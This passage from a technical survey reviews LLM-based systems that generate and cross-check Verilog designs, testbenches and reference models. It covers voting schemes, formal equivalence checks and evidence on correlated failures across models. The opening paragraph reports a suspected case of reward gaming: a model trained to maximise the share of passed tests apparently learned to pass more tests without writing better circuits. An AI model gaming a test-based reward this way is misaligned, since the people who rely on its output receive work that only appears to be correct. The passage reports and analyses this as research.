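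However, these testbenches had been matched to existing reference code, so they were probably more reliable than tests written from a specification alone. The benefit of ranking by tests was also modest. When Wang and colleagues instead preferred designs worded more like the original code, pass@1 was 52.6% on RTLLM and 48.2% on VerilogEval. Tests had a clearer advantage when the model could make five attempts, with 66.4% on RTLLM compared with 62.0% for similar wording.

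Pass@1 fell to 49.3% on RTLLM and 45.4% on VerilogEval when training used the share of passed tests as a reward to maximise instead of as a way to compare two designs. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to pass more test cases without writing better circuits. This could plausibly happen in any system that optimises for a high test score. But the same training method also lowered pass@1 when the reward was similarity to the original code, so the method itself may explain some or all of the decline.

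## Deciding whether the design or the testbench is wrong

When a simulation fails, the log shows that two values differ, but not whether the design or the testbench is wrong. AIVRIL2 always treats the design as wrong, even when the error is in an expected value, and MAGE leaves the decision to a single judge agent. Other systems generate many versions of the design or the oracle and decide by a vote among them.

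### CorrectBench: twenty designs test the testbench

*CorrectBench* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a check on the expected outputs to AutoBench, the same group's earlier testbench generator. CorrectBench needs only the specification. It relies on AutoBench testbenches being divided into scenarios, each a short series of inputs that tests one kind of behaviour.

1. AutoBench writes a testbench.
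2. A language model writes 20 RTL designs from the same specification. Some will be wrong, and the system does not know which. It discards any with syntax errors and writes replacements if more than half have them.
3. A simulator runs every design through the testbench. The results form a matrix with a row for each design and a column for each scenario, and each cell records whether the design's outputs matched the expected ones.
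4. If 70% of the designs disagree with the testbench in a scenario, CorrectBench marks that scenario, and therefore the testbench, as wrong. There is one exception: if more than 25% of the designs match the testbench in every scenario, CorrectBench accepts it.
5. A language model corrects a rejected testbench. It receives the specification, the code and a list of the wrong, correct and uncertain scenarios. It first explains why the errors occurred, where they are in the code and how to fix them, and then rewrites the code.
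6. CorrectBench checks the new version in the same way. After three unsuccessful corrections it starts again with a new testbench, and after ten restarts it gives up and returns the latest one.

The 70% rule assumes that the designs' errors are roughly random. If they are, most of the designs are unlikely to fail in the same scenario, so a column full of mismatches suggests that the testbench is wrong.

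### Five designs and four scenarios

Suppose a specification describes a counter that pauses when an input is 1 and restarts "when the count reaches 10". The user wants the output to run from 0 to 9 and return to 0, so 10 never appears. The testbench checks for this, but it also wrongly requires the counter to keep counting when the input is 1.

Only design D is correct. The other four output 10 for one cycle before restarting. C also mishandles a reset in the middle of a count, and E ignores the pause input.

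| Design | Count from 0 to 5 | Pause | Reset in mid-count | Restart after 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | match | mismatch | match | mismatch |
| B | match | mismatch | match | mismatch |
| C | match | mismatch | mismatch | mismatch |
| D (correct) | match | mismatch | match | match |
| E | match | match | match | mismatch |
| **Designs that disagree** | 0% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| **Does CorrectBench blame the testbench?** | No | Yes | No | Yes |
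| **Is the testbench wrong?** | No | Yes | No | No |

The rule works in the first three scenarios. Four designs handle the pause correctly and disagree with the testbench, so the testbench is marked wrong. C's faulty reset causes only one mismatch, so the testbench is still accepted. In the last scenario, the testbench and design D are right, but the testbench is marked wrong because the other four designs are based on the same misreading.

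The correction step could now make the testbench worse. If the model fixes only the pause, 80% of the designs still fail to match the testbench on the restart, and CorrectBench rejects it again. Design D now matches in every scenario, but it is only 20% of the designs, too few for the exception. If the model instead changes the expected value after 9 from 0 to 10, designs A and B match in every scenario. They are 40% of the designs, so CorrectBench accepts a testbench that rejects the only correct design.

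In a multi-agent design system, the circuit under test usually comes from the same model as the 20 designs. It will often resemble A or B, in which case the "corrected" testbench will pass it.

The exception can also let through a wrong testbench. With 20 usable designs, "more than 25%" means at least six. If six designs share the testbench's mistake and otherwise agree with it, CorrectBench accepts the testbench even when the other 14 disagree.

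### What CorrectBench achieved

Qiu and colleagues ran CorrectBench with GPT-4o on the 156 human-written VerilogEval problems and averaged the results over five runs. They compared it with AutoBench and with prompting the same model directly. The table gives results, in percent, for the Eval1 (reference design) and Eval2 (mutant) tests from the AutoBench experiments.

| Measure | Direct request | AutoBench | CorrectBench |
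|---|---|---|---|
| Eval1 | 40.00 | 57.05 | 79.49 |
| Eval2 | 33.33 | 52.18 | 70.13 |
| Eval2, circuits without registers | 53.58 | 69.14 | 84.20 |
| Eval2, circuits with registers | 11.47 | 33.87 | 54.93 |

The most useful change for a repair loop is the fall in false alarms. About 40% of the AutoBench testbenches that compiled rejected the reference design, compared with about 20% for CorrectBench. CorrectBench's rate was still 28% for circuits with registers.

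CorrectBench produced 28 more acceptable testbenches than AutoBench, mostly by discarding bad testbenches and generating new ones. Qiu and colleagues credit about 27 of the 28 to the check that identifies bad testbenches. The correction step played a significant part in only nine of those 27, and a fresh attempt was enough in the rest.

The check correctly classified 88.85% of 1,560 existing testbenches that had already been labelled correct or wrong. A rule that blamed the testbench only if every design disagreed with it let too many wrong testbenches through. A 50% threshold had similar overall accuracy but recognised only 92.34% of the correct testbenches, fewer than the 70% threshold did.

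The 1,560 testbenches came from the AutoBench experiments, in which about half accepted the reference design and 45% passed Eval2. If this set had similar proportions, the check's overall accuracy of 88.85% implies that it accepted at least about 14% of the wrong testbenches. Qiu and colleagues chose the threshold using the same 156 problems on which they report the final results, but with only three options, they had little room to tune it.

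The check takes a lot of computation because the system writes 20 circuits to examine one testbench. In the worst case, it writes 11 testbenches and corrects each one three times.

### ConfiBench: leaving out doubtful scenarios

*ConfiBench* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two features to CorrectBench. A mask removes scenarios in which the system has little confidence, and an ensemble combines several testbenches for the same circuit. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats ConfiBench as a journal extension of CorrectBench, not a separate system.

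ConfiBench's overall pass rate is 72.22%, compared with CorrectBench's 70.13%, a difference of about three problems out of 156. Zheng and colleagues write that ConfiBench improves on the earlier systems especially for circuits with registers, but the published pass rates don't show an advantage over CorrectBench there. Qiu and colleagues report a gain of 21.06 percentage points over AutoBench on these circuits, which gives 54.93%, the same as CorrectBench. If that figure is right, ConfiBench's whole improvement over CorrectBench came from circuits without registers, where the pass rate would have risen from 84% to about 88%.

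ConfiBench reports that its testbenches accept the reference design much more often than CorrectBench's do, particularly for circuits with registers. Masking removes checks, so it would tend to raise the acceptance rate even if the expected outputs had not improved.

However, masking a scenario also stops the testbench from detecting faults that appear only in that scenario. In the counter example, suppose the system masks both the pause and the restart. Design D, which failed the full testbench, now passes, so the false alarm disappears. But A, B and E also pass, and all three are wrong. A scenario looks doubtful when many designs fail it, but they may fail because the model often gets that part of the circuit wrong, so masking can remove the tests that matter most.

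An ensemble of testbenches can recover some of what masking loses. If one testbench has the wrong expected value for the pause and another has the right one, the second can still test the pause. This works only if the testbenches make different mistakes. Every correct testbench for the counter would expect a restart after 9 and face the same four objections.

### PRO-V: several reference models and a judge

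PRO-V, developed at the University of California San Diego like MAGE, uses voting to choose the expected outputs rather than the designs. The original system, from June 2025, samples several Python testbench programs and selects among them. When the simulation fails, a language model helps the compiler decide whether the design or the testbench is wrong. *PRO-V-R1* describes a later version with a small model trained for the job.

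1. One agent writes a short Python script that produces the test inputs. Language models often make mistakes when they write out long numbers, and a script can produce a 256-bit input exactly.
2. A second agent writes five Python reference models from the specification. Each computes a full set of expected outputs for the same inputs.
3. A majority vote selects the most consistent set.
4. A judge agent reviews the selected outputs. It can change, add or delete single entries without rewriting the whole file. If necessary the process repeats, up to three times.
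5. The simulator runs the design under test and compares its outputs with the final expected values.

The vote takes place before the design runs, so a faulty design cannot influence it. PRO-V writes five programs in each round, compared with CorrectBench's 20 circuits. PRO-V-R1 averaged 91 seconds per problem, compared with 805 seconds for CorrectBench with an untrained model of the same size. Part of that difference came from the shorter reasoning of PRO-V-R1's trained model.

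One example shows how all five reference models could give the same wrong answer. In Verilog, bit 0 of a four-bit signal is normally the rightmost bit, while position 0 of a Python string is the leftmost character. Given a state machine with a multi-bit input, the untrained model treated the input as a string and read the wrong bits. The mistake comes from a tendency of the model, so there is a good chance that several samples would repeat it. The vote would then select the wrong answer, and only the judge could catch it. After training, the model read the bits correctly.

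Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, was first fine-tuned on examples whose expected outputs matched those of a correct design. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on further problems, with a reward when the reference model it generated matched the correct design on every test.

The evaluation used two measures on VerilogEval version 2. Functional correctness is the same as Eval1. Robust fault detection is a stricter form of Eval2, in which the testbench must give the same verdict as the reference testbench on all ten mutants instead of 80%. The table reports both measures as percentages, along with the percentage of testbenches that compile and run.

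| Model and system | Runs | Functional correctness | Robust fault detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B with CorrectBench | 47.4 | 25.6 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3-8B with PRO-V | 64.7 | 39.1 | 28.2 |
| After training on examples | 93.6 | 50.6 | 27.6 |
| After practice with rewards (PRO-V-R1) | 94.9 | 57.7 | 34.0 |

In the headline comparison, the last row scores 57.7% for functional correctness, against 25.7% for CorrectBench (25.6% in the detailed results), and 34.0% for fault detection, against 21.8%. The two differ in both system and model. With the same untrained model, PRO-V scored 13.5 points higher than CorrectBench in functional correctness, and training added another 18.6 points.

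Training mainly helped the model produce testbenches that run. Of the testbenches that ran, 60% accepted the reference design before training (39.1 out of 64.7) and 61% did afterward (57.7 out of 94.9). The extra testbenches may belong to harder problems, in which case holding the share steady is an achievement. But it's not clear that the expected outputs became more reliable on the problems the system could already handle.

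The smaller gain in fault detection is also understandable, because no part of the reward depended on catching faults. The agent that writes the test inputs received a reward if the testbench ran and its output was in the right format.

CorrectBench's 25.6% with Qwen3-8B is not strong evidence against its method either. With GPT-4o, it reached 79.49% on the equivalent measure for the original VerilogEval set. CorrectBench has to produce both Verilog and Python, which Qwen3-8B struggles to do, and its vote among 20 designs helps little when the model can rarely write a correct one.

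### VRank: a vote with no expected outputs

CorrectBench writes 20 designs and uses them only to judge a testbench. *VRank* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) chooses the final circuit directly from such a group. Its testbench supplies inputs and prints the outputs without checking them against expected values, so the system never has to decide whether an expected value is wrong.

VRank first has a language model write up to 50 designs and a testbench with at least ten test cases. It simulates every design and puts those with identical outputs on every test in the same group. Each design *c* receives a score:

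R(c) = n − Σ ℓ(c, c′)

Here *n* is the number of designs, and ℓ(c, c′) is 1 if designs *c* and *c′* differ on any test and 0 otherwise. A design's score is therefore the size of its group. If ten designs form groups of five, three and two, the designs in those groups score 5, 3 and 2 respectively, and VRank picks a design from the group of five.

In an optional step, VRank finds a test on which the two largest groups differ and asks the model five times to work out the correct output from the specification. If enough of the answers (the threshold was 80%) match the second-largest group's output, that group takes first place.

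The table shows pass@1, in percent, on the original human-written VerilogEval problems. The reference testbenches graded the final choice but were not used to select it.

| Model | Random draft | Largest group | With the extra reasoning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.4 | 66.6 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.8 | 57.5 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 41.8 | 48.5 | Not tested |
| CodeV-Qwen | 32.4 | 48.1 | Not tested |

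The average gain for the two GPT models was 10.5 percentage points with the reasoning step included. VRank removed 24% of GPT-4o's failures, which is close to what Pan and colleagues' system achieved by testing and repairing its designs. Using 20 drafts gave about 90% of the gain from using 50.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the assumption that correct designs agree with each other while wrong ones differ. They counted how many of GPT-4o's 7,800 drafts had the same outputs as at least one other draft for the same problem.

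| Draft | Matched another draft | Matched no other draft |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4,426 | 6 |
| Wrong | 1,135 | 2,233 |

A draft that matched no other was almost certainly wrong. A draft that matched another was correct 80% of the time, compared with 57% for all drafts. However, a third of the wrong drafts also had a match. Some of these may have matched a correct design because the test inputs didn't reveal the difference, but others must have shared a mistake.

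GPT-4o produced a correct group for 113 of the 156 problems, and that group was the largest for 107 of them. For the other 43 problems, no group was correct, but VRank still returned a wrong design. Zhao and colleagues do not report how large these wrong groups were, so an engineer can't tell how much to trust a large group.

Studying language models in general, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues argue in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* that majority votes often miss correct answers already among the samples. They train a small ranking model that considers other signals as well as frequency. For GPT-4o's circuits, though, choosing better between groups could have solved only six more problems, so the lack of any correct group was a much bigger limitation.

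Two later methods try to improve how drafts are selected. *VFocus* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that selection by agreement alone misses the chance to direct the model's reasoning to the most informative parts of a design. According to Xu and colleagues, VFocus first discards drafts whose reasoning was unusually short or long, then groups the rest as VRank does. They report a 30.9% improvement over DeepSeek-R1 and 16.3% over VRank. The DeepSeek baseline must have been below the 77.5% that Zhu and colleagues measured on VerilogEval version 2, because a 30.9% improvement on that score would exceed 100%.

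Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Cream Rises to the Top*, trained a separate model to compare each draft with the requirements. It reasons through test cases in text, so the tests don't have to be run. Like VeriAssist's walk-through, this method depends on how well the model can predict what a circuit will do.

### A majority drawn from one model

CorrectBench, ConfiBench, PRO-V and VRank all rely on agreement among many samples from the same model instead of trusting one sample. They can reach different results when the samples are wrong in different ways. Suppose four of 20 designs are correct and the other 16 each contain a different mistake in the same scenario. VRank picks one of the four correct designs because they form the largest group. CorrectBench classifies the testbench as wrong in that scenario because 80% of the designs disagree with it and four correct designs are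 too few for the exception. It can therefore reject correct expected outputs just because the scenario is difficult.

This matters more as circuits grow, because fewer drafts will be right. *CorrectRTL* (2026) argues that complete testbenches and reference models also become harder to generate for larger designs, so it breaks the design into parts and checks them with assertions. Xu and colleagues suggest that a system could first group and rank versions of each small module, then build the larger circuit from the highest-ranked versions.

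Neither approach helps when most of the samples share a misreading. Suppose the testbench is right in a scenario where 30% of a model's designs are wrong. CorrectBench's 70% rule marks the testbench as wrong if at least 14 of 20 designs disagree with it. The table gives the chance of this for two ways the errors could be spread.

| Share of designs that are wrong | Average | Chance of blaming a correct testbench |
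|---|---|---|
| 30% for every specification | 30% | About 0.03% |
| 90% for one specification in three, 0% for the others | 30% | About 33% |

In the first row, the mistakes are independent and the vote is almost always correct. In the second, nearly all designs contain the same mistake when the specification is ambiguous or difficult, so the vote fails on almost all such specifications. With 100 designs, the chance of error would fall nearly to zero in the first row but remain one in three in the second. Lowering it there would require some votes from a source that interprets the specification differently, such as another model family.

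## Independent reference models and cross-checking

Chip companies guard against shared misreadings by giving the same specification to two engineers. A design engineer writes the RTL, and a verification engineer separately writes a reference model in a language such as Python, C++ or SystemC. According to Yu and colleagues, neither engineer assumes the other's version is right. They run both versions on the same inputs, investigate each difference, and repeat until the outputs match.

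This works as long as the two engineers rarely make the same mistake. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 replace one or both engineers with language models, and they differ in how independent the two sides are.

### AutoVeriFix: a Python model as the oracle

The system in *AutoVeriFix*, from September 2025, writes the reference model first and then makes the RTL match it.

1. A language model reads the description and writes a Python class that imitates the circuit, along with some test inputs.
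2. The system runs the Python code on these inputs and measures line coverage. If it is below 85%, the model receives a list of the lines and branches it missed and writes more inputs.
3. The system turns the inputs and the Python model's outputs into a testbench.
4. A second language model writes the RTL from the same description and fixes any compilation errors.
5. The simulator runs the testbench. If the outputs differ from the Python model's, the second language model receives its code, the expected behaviour and the observed behaviour, and revises the RTL.

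One worked example is a state machine with four states, A to D, whose output is 1 only in D. The first test inputs, 1, 1 and 0, cover 60% of the Python code and take the machine from A to B and then to C. The output stays at 0, so a circuit that always outputs 0 would pass. After feedback, the model writes the sequence 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, which reaches D, so that circuit would fail.

The longer sequence still skips two of the eight transitions, from A when the input is 0 and from D when it is 1. An 85% threshold allows a gap of that size, so a design with a mistake in either transition could pass. The tool also measures coverage of the Python code, not the specification. If the Python model omits a rule, there is no line of code for that rule, so the tool cannot report it as missing.

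Coverage feedback nevertheless greatly reduced the share of passing designs that were wrong. Without it, 22% to 29% of the designs that passed GPT-4's testbenches were wrong, depending on the benchmark, as were about 30% of those that passed GPT-3.5's. With feedback, the shares fell below 9% for GPT-4 and below 12% for GPT-3.5. On RTLLM 2.0, GPT-4's share fell from 28.4% to 7.60%.

This figure, which the paper calls the false positive rate, is the share of accepted designs that were wrong, whereas a false-pass rate is usually a share of all wrong designs. On the human-written VerilogEval problems, the system raised GPT-4's pass@1 from 43.5% to 77.2%, and every design that failed the system's testbench was wrong. If 9% of the accepted designs were wrong, the testbenches accepted about 85% of all designs, including about a third of the wrong ones.

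More coverage could not have removed all of the remaining errors. On RTLLM 2.0, 6% of GPT-4's Python models were wrong, which could account for most of the remaining 7.60%.

AutoVeriFix depends on the Python model being more reliable than the RTL, because the loop changes only the RTL. The paper reports that GPT-4's Python models were correct for 94% to 98.6% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. A language model still generates both the Python model and the RTL from the same description. The paper describes two different language models, but it lists each result under a single name, such as GPT-4, so the two were probably separate calls to the same one.

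### ChipMATE: two agents that never see each other's code

Yu and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on MAGE, presented ChipMATE in May 2026. They argue that earlier agent systems, including MAGE, assume a golden testbench, although in industry the tests do not exist until verification engineers write them, and even then may contain bugs. Li, Mandell and Pan showed that MAGE can run without a golden testbench but loses most of its advantage. Yu and colleagues also argue that chip companies keep their development servers offline and cannot send designs to a commercial model. ChipMATE therefore uses small models, with four or nine billion parameters, that a company can run and train itself.

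1. A Verilog agent and a Python agent each write three candidates from the specification.
2. A tool runs the Verilog and the Python on 1,000 random stimuli and compares their outputs cycle by cycle.
3. If they disagree, each agent receives its own recent code and a description of the mismatches, with the inputs and both outputs. The prompt warns that either agent may be wrong and tells each to change its code only if it thinks that code is at fault.
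4. The system keeps a correction only if the share of matching outputs rises. Otherwise it goes back to the last accepted version.
5. The loop ends when the outputs agree or after three turns.

Neither agent sees the other's code, so neither can copy a faulty line from it. But from the second turn on, each agent sees the other's outputs, and the system rewards any change that brings the two sets of outputs closer. In the earlier example of the *done* pulse, suppose the Verilog agent correctly chooses cycle 10 and the Python agent chooses cycle 11. Moving either pulse to match the other produces complete agreement, and the rule in step 4 accepts either change.

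The random stimuli can also miss faults that take many cycles to appear. If the tool chose the reset signal by a coin flip in each of 1,000 consecutive cycles, only about one run in 2,000 would include 20 consecutive cycles without a reset. The tool would almost always miss a fault that needs that long to appear, unless it treats resets differently from other inputs.

The table compares pass@1, in percent, for the Verilog agent alone, the two agents together, and the Python agent alone. The Python agent's figure is the share of its reference models that are correct.

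| Benchmark | 4B: Verilog alone | 4B: together | 4B: Python alone | 9B: Verilog alone | 9B: together | 9B: Python alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval v2 | 67.4 | 75.0 | 77.6 | 75.3 | 80.1 | 82.4 |
| RTLLM 2.0 | 68.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 | 71.9 | 75.8 | 77.3 |
| ChipBench, single modules | 26.7 | 33.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| CVDP, code generation | 24.7 | 32.1 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 40.4 | 43.3 |

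On VerilogEval version 2, cross-checking removed 23% of the smaller Verilog agent's failures and 19% of the larger one's, slightly less than Pan and colleagues' system achieved with generated tests. In every row, the combined score lies between the two agents' individual scores. Yu and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of the reference model sets the upper limit for the whole system. This limit holds in their results but isn't inevitable, since a Verilog agent could in principle keep a correct answer when the Python agent is wrong.

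The backtracking rule in step 4 was essential. When the system accepted every correction, pass@1 on VerilogEval fell by 11.6 to 14.3 points, well below the score of the Verilog agent working alone. With backtracking, it was 4.3 or 4.4 points above that agent's score. The best setting was three candidates and three turns, and adding more of either did not help.

ChipMATE can design a new circuit without a known correct design to compare against, but its training used many. Each agent first learned from examples and then practised with a reward for code that behaved like a known correct design. When the agents trained together, they earned a small reward for agreement itself and a bonus if they resolved a mismatch and both ended up correct. The bonus teaches them not to settle on a shared wrong answer.

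The two agents also have much of their training in common. Both start from the same Qwen3.5 base model. The Verilog agent was trained on a public set of 87,000 Verilog problems, and most of the Python agent's 64,400 examples are translations of the same circuits. DeepSeek-R1 wrote some of those translations, and a script produced others by parsing the Verilog and turning each block of logic into a Python function. If descriptions in the Verilog set are misleading, both agents may have learned the same misinterpretation. Yu and colleagues do not report how often the trained agents agreed on a wrong answer.

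### When the reference model is weaker than the design

Yu and colleagues' results for untrained models undermine the assumption behind AutoVeriFix. On VerilogEval version 2, GPT-5.5 wrote correct Verilog for 84.7% of the problems but correct Python reference models for only 61.5%. On RTLLM 2.0, the figures were 63.2% and 48.5%. The gap was small on CVDP, and GPT-5.5 did slightly better in Python on ChipBench.

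These two VerilogEval figures set a minimum rate of false alarms, regardless of how errors in the designs and reference models are correlated. If 84.7% of the designs and 61.5% of the reference models are correct, then in at least 23.2% of pairs the design is correct and the reference model is wrong. A comparison that exposed every difference would flag at least 27% of the correct designs (23.2 out of 84.7). A loop that always responded to a mismatch by changing the RTL would then make many of those designs worse.

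The figures of 61.5% for GPT-5.5 and 96.15% for GPT-4, a much older model, are hard to reconcile because they come from nearly the same circuits. The two groups probably measured different things. *AutoVeriFix* defines a correct Python model only as one that gives the expected outputs when it runs, while Yu and colleagues compare each model with a correct circuit cycle by cycle. Other results are closer to the lower figure. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, about half of the testbenches AutoBench generated with GPT-4 Turbo, which also have Python checkers, accepted the reference design. When Yu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 correct Verilog and asked for an equivalent Python model, it succeeded only 17% of the time on the first try.

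Ordinary Python seldom involves clock cycles or fixed-width arithmetic, which may explain why skill in the language does not carry over. Training closed the gap, raising the four-billion-parameter Python agent from 46.8% to 77.6%, ahead of its Verilog counterpart.

### Veri-Sure: proofs from a model-written contract

A formal proof that two circuits are equivalent rules out any difference between them, including those that random inputs can miss. *VERI-SURE* (Liu, Zhou and Jiang, 2026) describes a system that adds formal checks to a repair loop.

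An architect agent first turns the specification into a design contract, a structured file that lists the inputs and outputs, the active clock edge, the type of reset, the delay of each output, and a summary of the circuit's function. If the specification leaves a choice open, the architect makes the choice and records it. The other agents then write the testbench and the RTL from this contract.

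If the design fails, two further agents look for the cause. One writes assertions about timing, which the simulator monitors. The other writes a small reference circuit from the contract, covering the outputs that depend only on current inputs, and uses a solver to try to prove that the design matches this circuit for all inputs.

In one case, the circuit multiplies two signed 8-bit numbers. The top bit of each should have a weight of −128, but the draft gave it a weight of +128 in the second number, so the circuit would have computed 1 × −1 as 255. The solver found inputs that exposed the fault, and the debug agent corrected the one term involved.

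With GPT-5.2, Veri-Sure solved 93.30% of 209 problems, compared with 76.56% for GPT-5.2 alone. The set combined the 156 problems from VerilogEval version 2 with 53 harder ones that Liu and colleagues added. Without the formal checks, Veri-Sure's pass rate on the hardest third of the problems fell from 85.07% to 73.13%.

The proof shows only that the RTL agrees with a reference circuit. A language model derived that circuit from a contract, which a language model also wrote. Liu and colleagues checked all 209 contracts by hand and found errors in 12. Veri-Sure still solved nine of the 12 affected problems because its debug agent could use traces from the benchmark's golden testbench to correct its work. Veri-Sure also offers that testbench to the architect and the test-writing agent, and requires the final design to pass it. It therefore had access to the golden testbench when it scored 93.30%,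 and a user without one would not have had this protection from the faulty contracts.

Generated assertions can also be wrong. In another published case, an assertion is supposed to detect a register that changes on the falling clock edge. It compares the output at one falling edge with the output at the previous one. A correct register may change at the rising edge in between, so the assertion would flag correct behaviour as an error. Liu and colleagues treat all results of this kind as hints for the debug agent and never as grounds for accepting a design.

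*Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (2026) describes a similar dependence. For each problem, the same language model writes one set of assertions and ten candidate designs, which are all checked against that set. If the model misreads the specification when writing the assertions, the error affects the assessment of all ten designs.

### NoTB: proven agreement across model families

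VRank checks for agreement among designs from one model, but only on a generated set of inputs. *NoTB* (Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead takes designs from four separately developed model families and uses a formal tool to decide whether two designs are equivalent.

1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 Coder each write five designs from the specification.
2. JasperGold, a commercial verification tool, tries to prove that pairs of designs give identical outputs for every sequence of inputs. An inconclusive result counts as no match.
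3. NoTB puts designs with proven equivalence in the same group and selects the largest group.
4. It counts the model families in that group. If the count reaches a threshold, NoTB accepts the group. Otherwise it leaves the specification to the normal verification process.

In NoTB, four differently trained versions of a language model read the specification only to write the designs. NoTB has no expected outputs and does not repair anything.

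Alvanaki and colleagues tested it on 78 code-generation tasks from CVDP, 70 of which were usable, and used the official tests only to grade the results. The largest group included all four families for 19 specifications (27%), and it was correct for 18 of them (94.7%). It included at least three families for 23 specifications and was correct for 20 of them. The table splits these results by the exact number of families in the largest group.

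| Families in the largest group | Specifications | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 19 | 18 | 95% |
| Three | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Two | 11 | 9 | 82% |
| One | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| All | 70 | 44 | 63% |

Agreement among all four families is clearly a good sign, but with only 19 cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide (75% to 99%). The middle rows have too few cases to rank. At the strictest threshold, the method also defers 26 of the 44 specifications for which its chosen group was correct.

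The results depended on the formal tool as well as the mix of models. Alvanaki and colleagues also grouped the same designs by simulation, using testbenches from different language models. When designs from all four model families agreed under Claude's testbenches, only 43% of the groups were correct, compared with 84% under Gemini's or GPT's. For one data encoder, all twenty designs fell into a single group under Claude's tests, although four were wrong, because no test input exposed the difference.

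The wrong groups are the closest thing to a measurement of shared mistakes in RTL. The largest group was wrong for 26 specifications. For five of these, it contained designs from at least two families, and for one of the five, from all four. JasperGold had proved that the designs within each group behaved identically on every possible input, and all of them failed the official tests. Independent errors would almost never produce the same wrong behavior, since a circuit can be wrong in so many ways.

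Five out of 26 could be too low or too high an estimate of shared mistakes. The method misses designs that share a misreading but differ in some other detail, because it puts them in separate groups. On the other hand, the official tests may have rejected some of the five for following a defensible reading of an ambiguous specification.

The table also does not prove that a match is more trustworthy when the models come from different families. All four models produce the same correct circuit from easy specifications and different circuits from hard ones, and this alone would produce much of the pattern. A fairer comparison would test twenty designs from one model against five from each of four models, using the same specifications and formal tool.

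### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Long before language models existed, engineers asked whether separately written programs fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program, and a voter compares the outputs while the system runs. Some engineers proposed a less laborious use that closely resembles ChipMATE. They would run two versions on many inputs and assume that both were right wherever the outputs agreed, so nobody would have to work out the correct answers.

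*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of the idea. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification to analyse radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The specification had been used in an earlier experiment, which had exposed its ambiguities. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

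Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their results with those of a carefully checked 28th program. Six of the 27 never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the inputs.

But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, about ten times the 126 or so that their individual failure rates would imply if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

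The shared failures occurred at more than one university, and the specification did not cause them. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. Roughly half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that testing removes random slips but leaves shared misconceptions.

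Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result concerns one small application and student programmers. It means that several versions together are less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they are useless. Supporters of N-version programming objected to the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites a partial replication by Hatton that also found no independence, though Hatton later argued that several versions can still bring useful gains. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment could establish independence at the extreme reliability life-critical systems require.

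Language models should be more prone to common failures than these students were. The students were different people with different educations, and their specification had no known ambiguities. AutoVeriFix and ChipMATE use, or probably use, two copies of one base model, and circuit descriptions often leave details open.

### What separate contexts, languages and models remove

The systems in this section combine several kinds of separation, each of which prevents a different kind of mistake.

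| What is separate | Mistakes it can prevent | Mistakes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Copying an error from the other file | Any misreading to which the model is prone |
| Programming languages | Slips tied to one language, such as a reversed bit order | Misreadings that precede the code |
| Model families | Habits peculiar to one model | Ambiguities, and problems that are hard for every model |
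| Source of the expected outputs (a person or an existing program) | A language model's misreading of the text | That source's own errors |

A formal proof ensures that any difference between two files is found, but it doesn't make the files more independent, so it does not belong in this list.

The evidence for the first three rows comes mainly from ordinary software. The evidence for separate conversations is an experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, in which tests written without access to the faulty program caught more faults but still missed most of them.

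Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared languages and models directly. Twelve language models solved 224 programming-contest problems in five languages and with three styles of prompt. The researchers then formed groups of three or five programs, let each group vote on every test, and calculated:

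effectiveness = actual gain in reliability from voting / gain expected if failures were independent

A value of 1 would mean full independence, and 0 would mean that voting did not improve reliability. Groups of three programs scored 0.43 and groups of five scored 0.44. Groups from a single model scored below 0.3. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, but it would have reached about 0.95 if the programs had failed independently.

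The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of language or prompt. This weakens the case for pairing Python and Verilog within one model, the main form of separation in AutoVeriFix and ChipMATE. It supports NoTB's use of several model families, though even different models failed on the same tests far more often than chance would predict. Contest problems have precise specifications with a single correct behaviour, so ambiguity cannot explain the overlap. Nogueira and colleagues read the faulty programs and found that even failures on different tests often had the same root cause.

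These results may not apply exactly to circuits. Python and Verilog differ more than most pairs of software languages, because Python describes a sequence of steps while Verilog describes hardware that operates all at once. Some mistakes are likely in only one of the two languages. For example, PRO-V's reference models read bits from the wrong end of a Python string, and a cross-check would have exposed the error.

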